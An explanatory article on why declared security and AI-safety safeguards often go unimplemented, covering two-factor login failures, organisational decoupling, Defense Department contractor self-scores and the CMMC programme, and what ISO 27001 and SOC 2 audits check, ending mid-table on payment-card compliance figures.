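# The gap between declared and implemented safeguards in security and AI standards

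## What separates a declared safeguard from an implemented one

Organisations that hold sensitive data or build hazardous technology usually publish an account of how they keep it safe. A hospital group writes a security policy, a software vendor shows its customers a certificate, and an AI company posts a document on how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models. Some of the safeguards in these documents were never installed, were installed in only one part of the organisation, or worked for a while and then lapsed. Customers, regulators and insurers mostly see the documents rather than the systems they describe, so they can go on trusting a safeguard long after it has lapsed.

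Security professionals call a specific measure for reducing a risk a control. Two-factor login, also known as multi-factor authentication, is about the simplest example. Staff sign in with a password and then give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a thief who has only the password stays out. Suppose an organisation's policy requires two-factor login for all staff. The control can then be in any of four states, each more demanding than the one before:

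1. Declared: the organisation says that it has the control, or promises to have it.
2. Implemented: the control is in place across the whole scope of the declaration, which here means every member of staff on every system they log in to.
3. Operating over time: the control is still in place months later, after new hires, new software and requests for exceptions.
4. Effective: the control reduces the risk it is there to reduce, in this case the takeover of accounts by outsiders.

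The last three states match the definition of *security assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which an assessor tests whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". An organisation can fail at any of these points while its written policy stays the same.

### How two-factor login fails at each step

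Change Healthcare, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2022, runs the largest clearinghouse for payments to US health care providers. UnitedHealth required two-factor login across the company, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). Change also published security advice for the rest of the industry on its website. A November 2023 article advised radiology departments to adopt a "zero-trust" approach, in which the system verifies every instance of access. Three months later, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Change portal for remote access to desktops. UnitedHealth's chief executive admitted to senators in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) that the portal had no two-factor login. The intruders moved through Change's systems, copied data and, nine days after the first login, released software that encrypted the company's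 files. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million.

UnitedHealth's rule stated what ought to happen, so the one unprotected portal violated it without making it false. Readers are mistaken when they take the rule as a description of how the servers are set up.

Partial coverage is even easier to mistake for full implementation. Hamilton, Ontario, had started introducing two-factor login but had not finished when it suffered a cyberattack in February 2024. Its insurer rejected the city's claim for that reason, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). Before the attack, an official could have honestly said that the city used two-factor login.

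A control can also be in place everywhere and later lapse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had two-factor login on its account at the social network X, but in July 2023 staff had trouble logging in and asked X to turn off the second factor. According to the SEC (2024), it stayed off until January 9, 2024, when an intruder took over the account and falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. An inspector who checked the account before that July would have been right to pass it. The lapse may not have caused the takeover, because the intruder had already persuaded a telephone company to hand over the SEC's number and would have received the second factor if it had been a code sent by text message.

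A control can also be used by everyone, all the time, and still let attackers in. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) describes Tycoon 2FA, a service that criminals used to get past two-factor login. The victim types a password and a code into a fake sign-in page. The service captures both in real time, along with the session token that keeps the user signed in, and the criminal then uses the account as that user. Microsoft links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, including more than 55,000 of its own customers. It doesn't say how many had two-factor login switched on, so the total is not a failure rate.

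Still, there is good evidence that the control works in general. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks? (2023)* estimated that attackers compromised 0.0079% of commercial accounts with the second factor and 1.0071% of those without it, a 99.22% reduction in risk. Accounts with two-factor login may well belong to more careful organisations, which would make the control look more effective than it is, but an effect this large could be considerably overstated and still be substantial. The two findings are compatible because a second factor stops someone who has only a password, whereas Tycoon's customers went after the second factor too.

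FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for government use, now specifies in *Identification and Authentication* that multi-factor authentication must be "phishing-resistant", which in practice means methods such as security keys that respond only to the genuine site. A company that relies on text-message codes and one that has issued security keys can both truthfully say that all their staff use multi-factor authentication.

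### The documents in which organisations declare safeguards

A security standard is a published list of requirements that an organisation can adopt and that others can check it against. The best known is ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An attestation is an organisation's signed statement that it meets a requirement. The evidence is the organisation's own word, backed by whatever consequences it would face for signing a false statement. A certificate is an outside body's statement that the organisation met a standard within a stated scope. (SOC 2, which software vendors often show to customers, results in an auditor's report instead.) The scope matters because a certificate for a parent company's data centres can be valid without covering the portal of a firm the parent bought last year.

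AI companies have added two further kinds of document: voluntary commitments and safety frameworks. Voluntary commitments are short public promises, usually made at a government's invitation, like those the White House gathered in 2023 and those made at the Seoul summit in 2024. A safety framework is a company's longer, published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and eleven describe protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

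Many of these safeguards are conditional. The company promises stronger protection once a model reaches a threshold, so it does not break its promise by lacking that protection before then. However, a reader skimming the framework could easily assume the protection is already in place.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Listing these duties separately suggests that legislators did not assume a developer that wrote a framework would also implement it. The public can check online whether a framework has been written and published, while implementation and compliance concern what happens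 inside the company.

### Decoupling

Sociologists were studying this gap decades before safety frameworks existed. They call it decoupling, which means an organisation keeps a formal policy on display while its daily practice follows something else. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the idea. It argues that organisations adopt policies, programmes and departments partly because these help with the work, and partly because courts, professions and the public expect them. Adoption brings legitimacy and money whether or not the policy does any good. But the expected policy is general and the work is particular, so the two conflict. An organisation that rejects the policy loses support, while one that enforces it to the letter disrupts its own work and, in the paper's phrase, "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Keeping the policy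 while letting practice diverge from it avoids both problems.

The arrangement holds together because managers assume that their staff are doing their jobs, and outsiders assume the same of the managers. Inspection could undermine this assumption, so organisations keep inspections few and ceremonial. Outsiders go along with this. Meyer and Rowan list accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies among those who accept credentials at face value.

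This gap can arise without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may be the most reasonable way of getting people to do their best under rules that do not fit. Their paper is theoretical, offering propositions for others to test and drawing mainly on schools and hospitals, so it does not show how common decoupling is among companies that declare security controls. But they expected policy and practice to be tightly linked where outsiders can easily judge the product, and loosely linked where they cannot. Security is close to a worst case because customers cannot tell a well-protected service from an unprotected one until somebody attacks.

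*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) separated two gaps that earlier research had tended to treat as one. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not practise the policy, as at the Change portal. In means–ends decoupling, they practise it faithfully but it does not serve its purpose, as when a company equips every employee with login codes that a fake page can capture. Bromley and Powell argued that the means–ends gap has become the more common and more consequential of the two, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies prescribe. The drawbacks they listed included increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform and resources diverted from core goals. Their claim about how common the gap is was a judgement based on a critical review of existing research, and they did not count cases. If they are right,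 stricter inspection also leads staff to put their effort into whatever the inspector checks, which may have little to do with keeping attackers out.

### Gaps that nobody intended

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the decoupling was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. In security, too, practice can diverge from policy in many ways without anyone intending it.

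Cost and old equipment are the obvious reasons a declared safeguard goes unimplemented. Witty, UnitedHealth's CEO, described Change Healthcare as a forty-year-old company with many generations of technology. Health Exec's *Breached Change Healthcare server lacked multifactor authentication, UnitedHealth CEO admits* also quotes him as saying that UnitedHealth was still upgrading the technology it had acquired when the attack came. He had good reason to prefer that explanation, and a buyer with $13 billion to spend could presumably have afforded a second factor on one portal. The explanation is more persuasive for rural hospitals, and Witty asked that any mandatory minimum standards come with funding and training for them.

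Sometimes a declared safeguard isn't implemented because nobody is responsible for it. Hamilton's auditor recommended security improvements in 2021, but the city had not made most of them by the time of the attack. In a follow-up quoted in Hamilton Independent's *Recommendations from 2021 remained largely unimplemented leading up to City of Hamilton*, the auditor attributed the slow progress to the difficulty of coordinating people, processes, planning and governance. The city recruited its first chief information security officer only after the attack. Staff turnover causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. If an administrator grants a temporary exemption and takes another job before withdrawing it, the exemption can stay in place.

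Vague wording lets honest people disagree about whether a control is in place. Managers at the city of Toronto reported that they had fully implemented two of ten recommendations from security audits in 2016. The Toronto Auditor General found that they had not, because the steps taken did not fully address the problem or the intent of the recommendation. AI companies' frameworks are similarly vague. In the passages METR collected, xAI refers to procedures that it "may utilize", and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking either.

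Systems also change after the check. The SEC's account changed during a single support request. A company that buys another, replaces its login software or opens a new data centre has changed the system that the assessor checked, but its certificate stays the same. Motive matters a good deal in deciding a penalty, but it doesn't change how many safeguards are missing.

### Counting the gap

Take an organisation that has declared D safeguards, all of them due. An outsider goes through the evidence and verifies that V are in place, finds N absent, and cannot determine the status of the remaining U, so that D = V + N + U. A safeguard that covers only part of its declared scope belongs in N, since the organisation declared the whole. The share of declared safeguards that are missing then lies within these bounds:

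N/D ≤ gap ≤ (N + U)/D

The lower bound assumes that every undetermined safeguard is in place, and the upper bound assumes that none are. With D = 20, V = 11, N = 3 and U = 6, the gap is between 3/20 (15%) and 9/20 (45%). The distance between the bounds is always U/D, here 30 percentage points. Establishing whether one undetermined safeguard is in place narrows this distance by five points, lowering the upper bound if it is and raising the lower bound if it is not.

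Dropping the unknowns and reporting 3 out of 14, or about 21%, gives a fair estimate only if the unchecked safeguards resemble the checked ones. There is seldom reason to think they do, because companies tend to show the safeguards they are proud of and inspectors tend to go where they suspect trouble.

Secrecy works on the two bounds differently, as some variations on the same organisation show. Its actual safeguards are identical in every row.

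| What the outsider can see | V | N | U | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original evidence | 11 | 3 | 6 | 15% | 45% |
| The organisation withholds proof of five working safeguards | 6 | 3 | 11 | 15% | 70% |
| The organisation conceals the three absences | 11 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 45% |

An organisation can reduce its lower bound by hiding failures, so quoting only that bound rewards concealment. Keeping quiet about working safeguards raises the upper bound, which penalises organisations for secrecy if it is the only figure quoted. That secrecy may be justified, since a detailed public account of how an AI company guards its model weights would help a thief. The bounds also count every safeguard equally, though some matter more than others, and they don't measure whether the verified ones are effective.

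"Not shown" means there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a safeguard is in place, while "not done" means the organisation hasn't implemented it. Roll Call reported that Witty told senators UnitedHealth could not verify Change Healthcare's compliance with standard security practices before the purchase. At that stage, two-factor login at Change belonged in U, because recording it as either present or absent would have been a guess. The attack in February 2024 showed that one portal lacked it, which moved that portal from "not shown" to "not done".

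## Self-scored security controls and what inspectors found

The cheapest way to learn whether an organisation has put its safeguards in place is to ask it. The US Department of Defense, which the current administration also calls the War Department, does this with its contractors. It buys goods and services from about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Many of these companies hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical data on military equipment, which is not secret but still needs protection. Since October 2016, the department's contracts have required them to protect it with the controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171, which lists 110 requirements in 14 groups, ranging from two-factor login to the physical security of server buildings.

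A contractor can win work without meeting all 110 requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) explains that a contractor must implement each requirement or have a plan to do so, and that when it bids it attests that it complies or will comply. An honest attestation can therefore cover a control that is only planned. The department also asks contractors for a score to find out how much they have implemented.

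### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it has not met. The heaviest deductions are for controls whose absence could let an attacker take over the network or carry off the protected information. If a contractor has failed *a* five-point requirements, *b* three-point requirements and *c* one-point requirements, then:

score = 110 − (5a + 3b + c)

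With 10 five-point, 5 three-point and 10 one-point failures, the contractor loses 50 + 15 + 10 = 75 points and scores 35. A contractor that has met none of the requirements scores −203. Because the deductions differ in size, quite different contractors can arrive at the same number:

| Five-point failures | Three-point failures | One-point failures | Score | Requirements met, out of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
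| 10 | 5 | 10 | 35 | 85 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 95 |
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 55 |

So the score is a rough measure of how exposed a contractor is, and a poor measure of how many controls it is missing.

The current rule, in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, gives no credit for partly implementing most requirements, so a control that covers half the company usually earns nothing. Two-factor login is one of the few exceptions. A contractor loses five points if nobody uses it, but three if only administrators and people logging in remotely do.

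The contractor works out its score by reviewing its own system security plan, which describes its systems and how it meets each requirement. It then enters the score in a Department of Defense database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. The department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020) calls this a Basic assessment and assigns it a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated the score itself. For more confidence, the department has to send its own staff to do the assessment. It has therefore never regarded a self-score as strong evidence, although it has had little other evidence for most contractors.

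### MORSECORP's 104

On January 21, 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor for the US Army and Air Force, gave itself a score of 104. Only six points were missing, which means it was reporting between two and six unmet requirements. In July 2022 an outside consultant examined the same company and arrived at −142. It found that MORSECORP had implemented 22% of the controls, or about 24 of the 110. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the sequence of scores:

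| Date | Score | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 104 | MORSECORP's own assessment, submitted to the department |
| July 2022 | −142 | Outside consultant, not submitted |
| June 2023 | 57 | Outside assessment, submitted |
| October 2023 | 82 | Outside assessment, submitted |
| May 2024 | 110 | Outside assessment, submitted |

MORSECORP's head of security sued the company on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, summarises his complaint. He alleged that within weeks of joining he saw several violations of the department's rules and reported them to senior executives, including the chief executive, who disregarded him more than once before agreeing to bring in the consultant. He also alleged that after the consultant's report confirmed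 his concerns, the company neither fixed the problems nor corrected its score. MORSECORP replaced its score of 104 in June 2023, more than ten months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which $851,000 went to the former head of security. It admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls between January 2018 and February 2023, and that its email provider had not met the required federal standard. It also admitted that it had no consolidated system security plan until January 21, 2021, the day it submitted its score of 104. That score was supposed to come from a review of the plan.

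It is unclear from the admissions whether anyone at MORSECORP knew in 2021 that the score was wrong. According to Alston & Bird, the Justice Department alleged that the company did know. Crowell & Moring describe the case as the first such settlement over a failure to update a score after a worse outside result. It is hard to believe that the original score was right. Some controls may have lapsed in the eighteen months between the two assessments, but about 80 would have had to, and the company admits falling short throughout.

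Crowell & Moring points out that the rules did not expressly require a contractor to update its score when an outside assessment produced a lower one. The firm warns clients that ignoring a large difference is legally dangerous, but also suggests that they consider commissioning such assessments under attorney-client privilege, so that investigators are less likely to be able to use the findings. This is reasonable advice for a client, but if contractors follow it, they will learn how large their gap is while the department keeps relying on the old score.

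Like MORSECORP, LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, scored near the bottom of the scale. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a compliance-software vendor's log, records that government assessors gave it a score of −170. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to resolve allegations that it had knowingly submitted false claims. Such cases show that a contractor can fall far short of what its contract requires. They come to light because an employee complains or the government investigates, so we can't use them to estimate how many other scores are wrong.

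### What inspectors found at contractors

To estimate how common missing controls are, an inspector has to visit companies that nobody has accused of anything. The Defense Department's inspector general tried this at the request of the Secretary of Defense and reported the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. This was a nonstatistical sample, so the results cannot be generalised to the rest. Seventeen of the 26 dropped out because their contracts had expired or did not involve protected information, or because they kept that information on government networks. The auditors added a tenth contractor to the remaining nine because they had inspected it for an earlier report and wanted to see whether it had dealt with its weaknesses.

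The auditors found deficiencies at all nine contractors. Some had failed to use two-factor login, enforce strong passwords, find and repair vulnerabilities, protect information on removable media such as USB drives, or track security incidents. Others had not limited staff to the systems their jobs required. Because the sample was not random, this result cannot be used to estimate the share of all eligible contractors with deficiencies. If it had been random, the auditors could have said with 95% confidence that the share was at least about 72%, since with any lower share p, the chance of finding deficiencies at all nine (p⁹) would have been below 5%.

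The same auditors also examined the department, and those findings may matter more. Contracting offices had no process for checking that contractors met the requirements, either before or after awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved protected information. For example, 17 of the 26 contractors in the auditors' sample turned out to have nothing for them to inspect. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the department did not know D, the number of safeguards contractors owed it, so it could not have put even loose bounds on the share that was missing.

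Some of the findings depended on a disputed standard. The auditors wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes without activity. The department's chief information office objected that federal rules did not allow it to impose these requirements on contractors, and the auditors disagreed. One contractor cut its lockout time from 60 minutes to 30, still twice what the auditors had recommended. A "deficiency" in such a report doesn't necessarily mean that the contractor had done nothing, or even that everyone in the department thought it had broken a rule.

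Three years later the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered ten universities and other research contractors. The auditors tested a selection of controls that they considered critical, and this time they gave a count for each:

| Control that was missing or inadequate | Contractors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Automated limits on the use of removable media | 5 |
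| Enforced two-factor login or strong passwords | 4 |
| Disabling of accounts after long inactivity | 4 |
| Prompt detection and repair of vulnerabilities | 3 |
| Encryption of workstation hard drives | 2 |
| Physical security controls | 2 |
| Monitoring of network traffic and scanning for viruses | 1 |
| An incident response plan | 1 |

These are basic measures. Disabling the account of someone who left last year takes little more than a list and a person responsible for it. Here too, there was disagreement about what counts as meeting a requirement. The official responsible for one contractor replied that it had met the requirements on encryption and removable media, but the auditors considered that it was relying on physical security, which would not do enough to stop an insider. The counts cover only ten research organisations, so the finding that four lacked two-factor login can't be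 generalised to all defence contractors.

The inspector general's 2023 special report drew on five audits from 2018 to 2023, covering 29 contractors. It also included what the inspector general's staff had seen while helping with five investigations of contractors that the Justice Department suspected of misstating their compliance. Weak logins were found in four of the five audits and two of the five investigations. Vulnerabilities that contractors had not identified or repaired in time were found in four audits and all five investigations.

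"Four of the five audits" means that auditors found the weakness at one or more contractors in each of four audits, not that 80% of contractors have it. The investigations are even less representative, because investigators chose companies they already suspected. But the same basic failures recurred, which suggests where to look first, and the DoD Office of Inspector General recommended using the list that way. It also reported that 24 recommendations about contractor oversight were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

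Neither the 2019 nor the 2022 audit tested the accuracy of self-scores. The 2019 audit came before the department made scores a condition of new contracts in late 2020, and the 2022 audit examined contracts older than that rule. Both audits therefore compared contract requirements with what inspectors found. Comparisons of a contractor's own score with an outsider's come from cases such as MORSECORP's.

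The US health department had inspected more organisations, though less closely. In 2016 and 2017 its Office for Civil Rights audited 166 health care providers, insurers and similar bodies, and 41 of their contractors, under HIPAA, the federal law that protects patients' records. Of the health care bodies whose security it reviewed, only 14% had substantially met the requirement to analyse the risks to their electronic records. In November 2024 the department's inspector general criticised the audits as too narrow because they had covered only 8 of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned administrative security measures and none concerned physical or technical ones, so a hospital could have passed without using two-factor login.

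### Higher scores and less confidence in them

Defence contractors' self-reported scores have risen a great deal. MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet on government technology, reported a survey of 302 contractors in which the average score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026. The average had been −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024. Contractors became less confident in their scores as the average rose. Among those that had submitted a score, the share who were extremely or very confident that it was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

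The survey was commissioned by CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services and benefits when contractors doubt their own scores. That is a reason for some caution, although a separate firm, Merrill Research, carried out the survey. The fieldwork took place in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). Contractors then expected outside assessments to begin within months.

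That timing allows at least two explanations for the fall in confidence. Contractors preparing for an outside assessor may have reviewed the requirements more carefully, added missing safeguards and learned how much evidence the assessment would require. They would then have had good reason both to raise their scores and to feel less sure of them. Or they may have knowingly raised their scores faster than they improved their security because they thought customers would expect a high number. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody inspected the respondents. Even the rise in the average score is uncertain, since a different mix of contractors may have answered each year and only 67% of those in the 2026 survey had submitted a score.

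A second vendor, the security technology company Kiteworks, surveyed 273 contractors in July 2026 and found higher confidence. MeriTalk (2026) reported that 96% said they were confident that their score would hold up under review. Only 60% had a current score in the department's database, so at least 36% were confident without having one there. Among the organisations that Kiteworks rated weakest, 80% were still confident. These results suggest that a contractor's confidence is a poor substitute for an inspection. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the difference between 65% and 96% doesn't show that confidence recovered between May and July.

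Both surveys cover only companies that agreed to answer a vendor's questions, and companies that have neglected their security may be less likely to take part. None of these percentages is therefore a rate for all defence contractors.

### Outside assessments and their suspension

The department responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024. For most contractors, CMMC mainly changed who would check the required controls, and added few new ones. At Level 1, companies that hold only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Level 2 applies the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and many contractors at that level would need a certificate from an outside assessor, a private firm vetted under the programme. Level 3, for the most sensitive work, adds 24 requirements checked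 by government assessors.

MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, supported the plan in its comments on the draft rule. It called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity" for ensuring that contractors implement what their contracts require, and cited the intrusions since 2017 as evidence. Several government bodies had assessed MITRE itself. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final rule published in the Federal Register, set out four phases over three years. Phase 1, which relies mainly on self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025 (Styles, *DoD Begins Phased Implementation Of CMMC Final Rule*, 2025). Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessments a year later.

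Early in 2026 it looked as if there would be too few assessors. According to Secureframe, contractors held 1,074 Level 2 certificates by the end of March, and 103 firms were authorised to carry out assessments. Not all of the department's roughly 200,000 suppliers needed a certificate, but far more than a thousand did. Also in March, GAO criticised the department for relying on private firms without documenting what it would do if there were too few. Officials replied that they could grant waivers, but GAO thought frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies were implementing the requirements.

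On July 13, 2026, the War Department (2026) announced that it was suspending Phase 2 and reviewing the whole programme. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that there were too few assessors to carry out the evaluations by November and that the cost was driving small firms away from defence work. Michael Duffey, the undersecretary in charge of acquisition, presented the decision as part of a push to speed up industrial production and described heavy cybersecurity regulation as a barrier to new companies.

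The cost argument rests on Small Business Administration estimates, quoted by MeriTalk, that compliance costs $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, the outside assessment accounts for roughly a third of the expense. Contractors still face the other two-thirds, because the suspension does not excuse them from implementing the controls. The shortage of assessors is a better argument for a delay. A contractor that can't bid without a certificate and can't find anyone to issue one loses work for reasons unrelated to its security.

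Davies also criticised the emphasis on checks at a single point in time and wanted a more dynamic programme, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The criticism is fair for any certificate, but it applies at least as much to self-assessment. For example, MORSECORP's self-assessed score of 104 stayed in the database for almost two and a half years.

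Outside assessments seem to catch problems that preparation misses. Of the contractors in the CyberSheath survey that had been through one, 97% had paid for outside help to prepare and most had gone early, but only 63% said they passed at the first attempt. This figure, too, is self-reported, and some contractors may have failed over paperwork rather than a missing control.

During the suspension, contracting officers may ask only for self-assessments. They must remove outside-assessment requirements from current solicitations and contracts, as Regulatory Oversight (2026) explains. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that the department suspended one way of verifying contractors' obligations without changing the obligations themselves. Contractors must still protect the information and report incidents, and the government can still send its own assessors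 to selected companies. In the Kiteworks survey, 48% of contractors did not know that they still had to assess themselves.

Some large contractors may keep demanding certificates from their suppliers. L3Harris Missile Solutions had asked suppliers for proof of certification by July 30, and the suspension does not require it to drop that demand. Assessment firms will still assess anyone who wants a certificate. But in civilian procurement, the government is moving towards self-assessment. A rule it proposed in June 2026 would extend similar security requirements to nearly all federal contractors and rely on their own attestations, without outside assessment.

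DefenseScoop reported in September that the review had drawn more than 1,100 responses from industry by its August deadline. Davies said that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because those who would have had to pay were the most likely to respond. The department had given its task force 60 days for the review and about two more weeks to write it up. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems. Outside assessments were to start on November 10, which has since passed. For most companies that hold the department's sensitive but unclassified information, the main evidence that they protect it is still the score they give themselves.

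## What a security audit or certificate checks

An outside assessor can catch a contractor that has misread a requirement, overlooked a server or lied about its score. But every assessor checks only the systems that the organisation has put forward, against a list of requirements, in a fixed number of days. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell what the assessment left out. Software buyers most often see the ISO 27001 certificate and the SOC 2 report, which auditors produce in quite different ways.

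### ISO 27001, from scope to surveillance visit

An ISO 27001 certificate covers a management system, which is the set of arrangements an organisation uses to decide which risks to its information matter, pick controls for them and check that the controls work. The organisation first sets the scope, which may be the whole company or a single product, office or data centre. It then lists the risks to the information within that scope and judges how likely and how harmful each one is. For each one, it can add a control, give up the risky activity, pass the risk to someone else such as an insurer, or accept it. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls. The organisation can omit any of them and still meet the standard if it justifies the omission in a document called the Statement of Applicability and the auditor accepts the reason.

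The outside audit has two stages. In the first, auditors from a certification body mostly read documents, such as the scope, the risk assessment, the policies and the results of the organisation's own internal audit, and decide whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff, watch procedures and inspect samples of records, on site or remotely, to check whether people do what the documents describe. A serious failing, which auditors call a major nonconformity, blocks the certificate until the organisation corrects it. For a minor one, a credible plan to correct it is usually enough, so a newly certified organisation may still have failings to correct. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

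The requirements that auditors check are abstract and leave a lot to interpretation. Danylak, Lins and colleagues (2022), in *Making Sense of Certification Internalization*, conducted 16 interviews about security and data protection certificates, including ISO 27001, with people at five IT providers and eight certification bodies or related organisations. They found that auditors relied mainly on the documents that companies have to keep, but also used interviews and technical tests. Companies disputed auditors' readings of the requirements, and some persuaded auditors to change them. One provider had no tool for keeping a required record of its data processing, and its team decided that knowing where to find the information was enough. Some security teams instead pointed auditors to failings, because their colleagues would act on an outsider's finding.

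### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is longer and more informative than a certificate. An accounting firm signs it, following rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's management first describes its system and the controls it says it operates, and signs a statement that the description is accurate. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. The criteria are general, so the company writes the specific controls itself. One company may promise to close a departing employee's account within a day and another within a month, and the auditor tests each against its own promise.

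To test a control, the auditor can ask staff how it works, watch them operate it, inspect records or repeat the procedure independently. Suppose the auditor picks 25 people who have left the company and finds that two still had working accounts after the deadline for removing them. The report lists this as an exception, often with a reply from management. The auditor then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to stop the company from meeting the criteria. If they aren't, the auditor gives an "unqualified" opinion, which means a favorable one. If they are, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, where the problems are severe and widespread, gives an adverse one. The company receives a SOC 2 report in every case, so a vendor can truthfully say that it has one whatever the auditor concluded.

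The reports also come in two types. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, commonly between three months and a year. For example, the SEC's account on X had no two-factor authentication from July 2023 until January 2024. A Type I report dated June 2023 could not have revealed this lapse, but a Type II report covering all of 2023 could have, if the account had been in scope and the auditor had tested it.

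### How a gap gets past an honest auditor

An audit can miss a gap in safeguards simply because its scope is narrow, which can leave out a whole subsidiary. In a SOC 2 report, the company can also exclude the controls of its suppliers, such as the firm that hosts its servers, and list controls that it expects customers to operate. If a customer never turns on two-factor login, the vendor's clean opinion gives little assurance that the customer's accounts are secure.

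Sampling lets through gaps that are inside the scope. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, of which 50, or 5%, lack two-factor login, and the auditor picks 25 at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a protected account, so the chance that all 25 are protected is about

(1 − 0.05)²⁵ ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of the time, then, the auditor finds nothing wrong. (The exact figure is 27%, because the auditor won't pick the same account twice.) More generally, if a share *p* of accounts lacks the control, a sample of *n* misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

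| Accounts lacking the control | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

A sample will usually reveal widespread neglect but is likely to miss the occasional forgotten system. If one of 1,000 systems is unprotected, a sample of 25 misses it 97.5% of the time, whereas an attacker can keep trying systems until they find it. The calculation assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list, but the company normally supplies that list, and the auditor can't pick an account that isn't on it. Some controls don't need sampling. Where one central setting forces every user to give a second factor, the auditor can inspect that setting and ask for the exemptions.

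The company also knows when the auditor is coming. Staff can bring records up to date, close old accounts and run an overdue scan the week before, and everything the auditor then sees is genuine. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* describes organisations that let controls slip during the year and attend to them only when the annual assessment approaches. An earlier edition, quoted by the trade outlet Digital Transactions, described a company that passes as "able to demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the selected sample".

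### What happens between assessments

The payment card industry has the best figures on controls that lapse after an audit. Businesses that handle card data must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, which has 12 groups of requirements, and many of them undergo a formal assessment every year. Some also have an assessor check them several months before the annual assessment is due. Verizon collects the results of these interim checks:

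| Year | Organisations with every required control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

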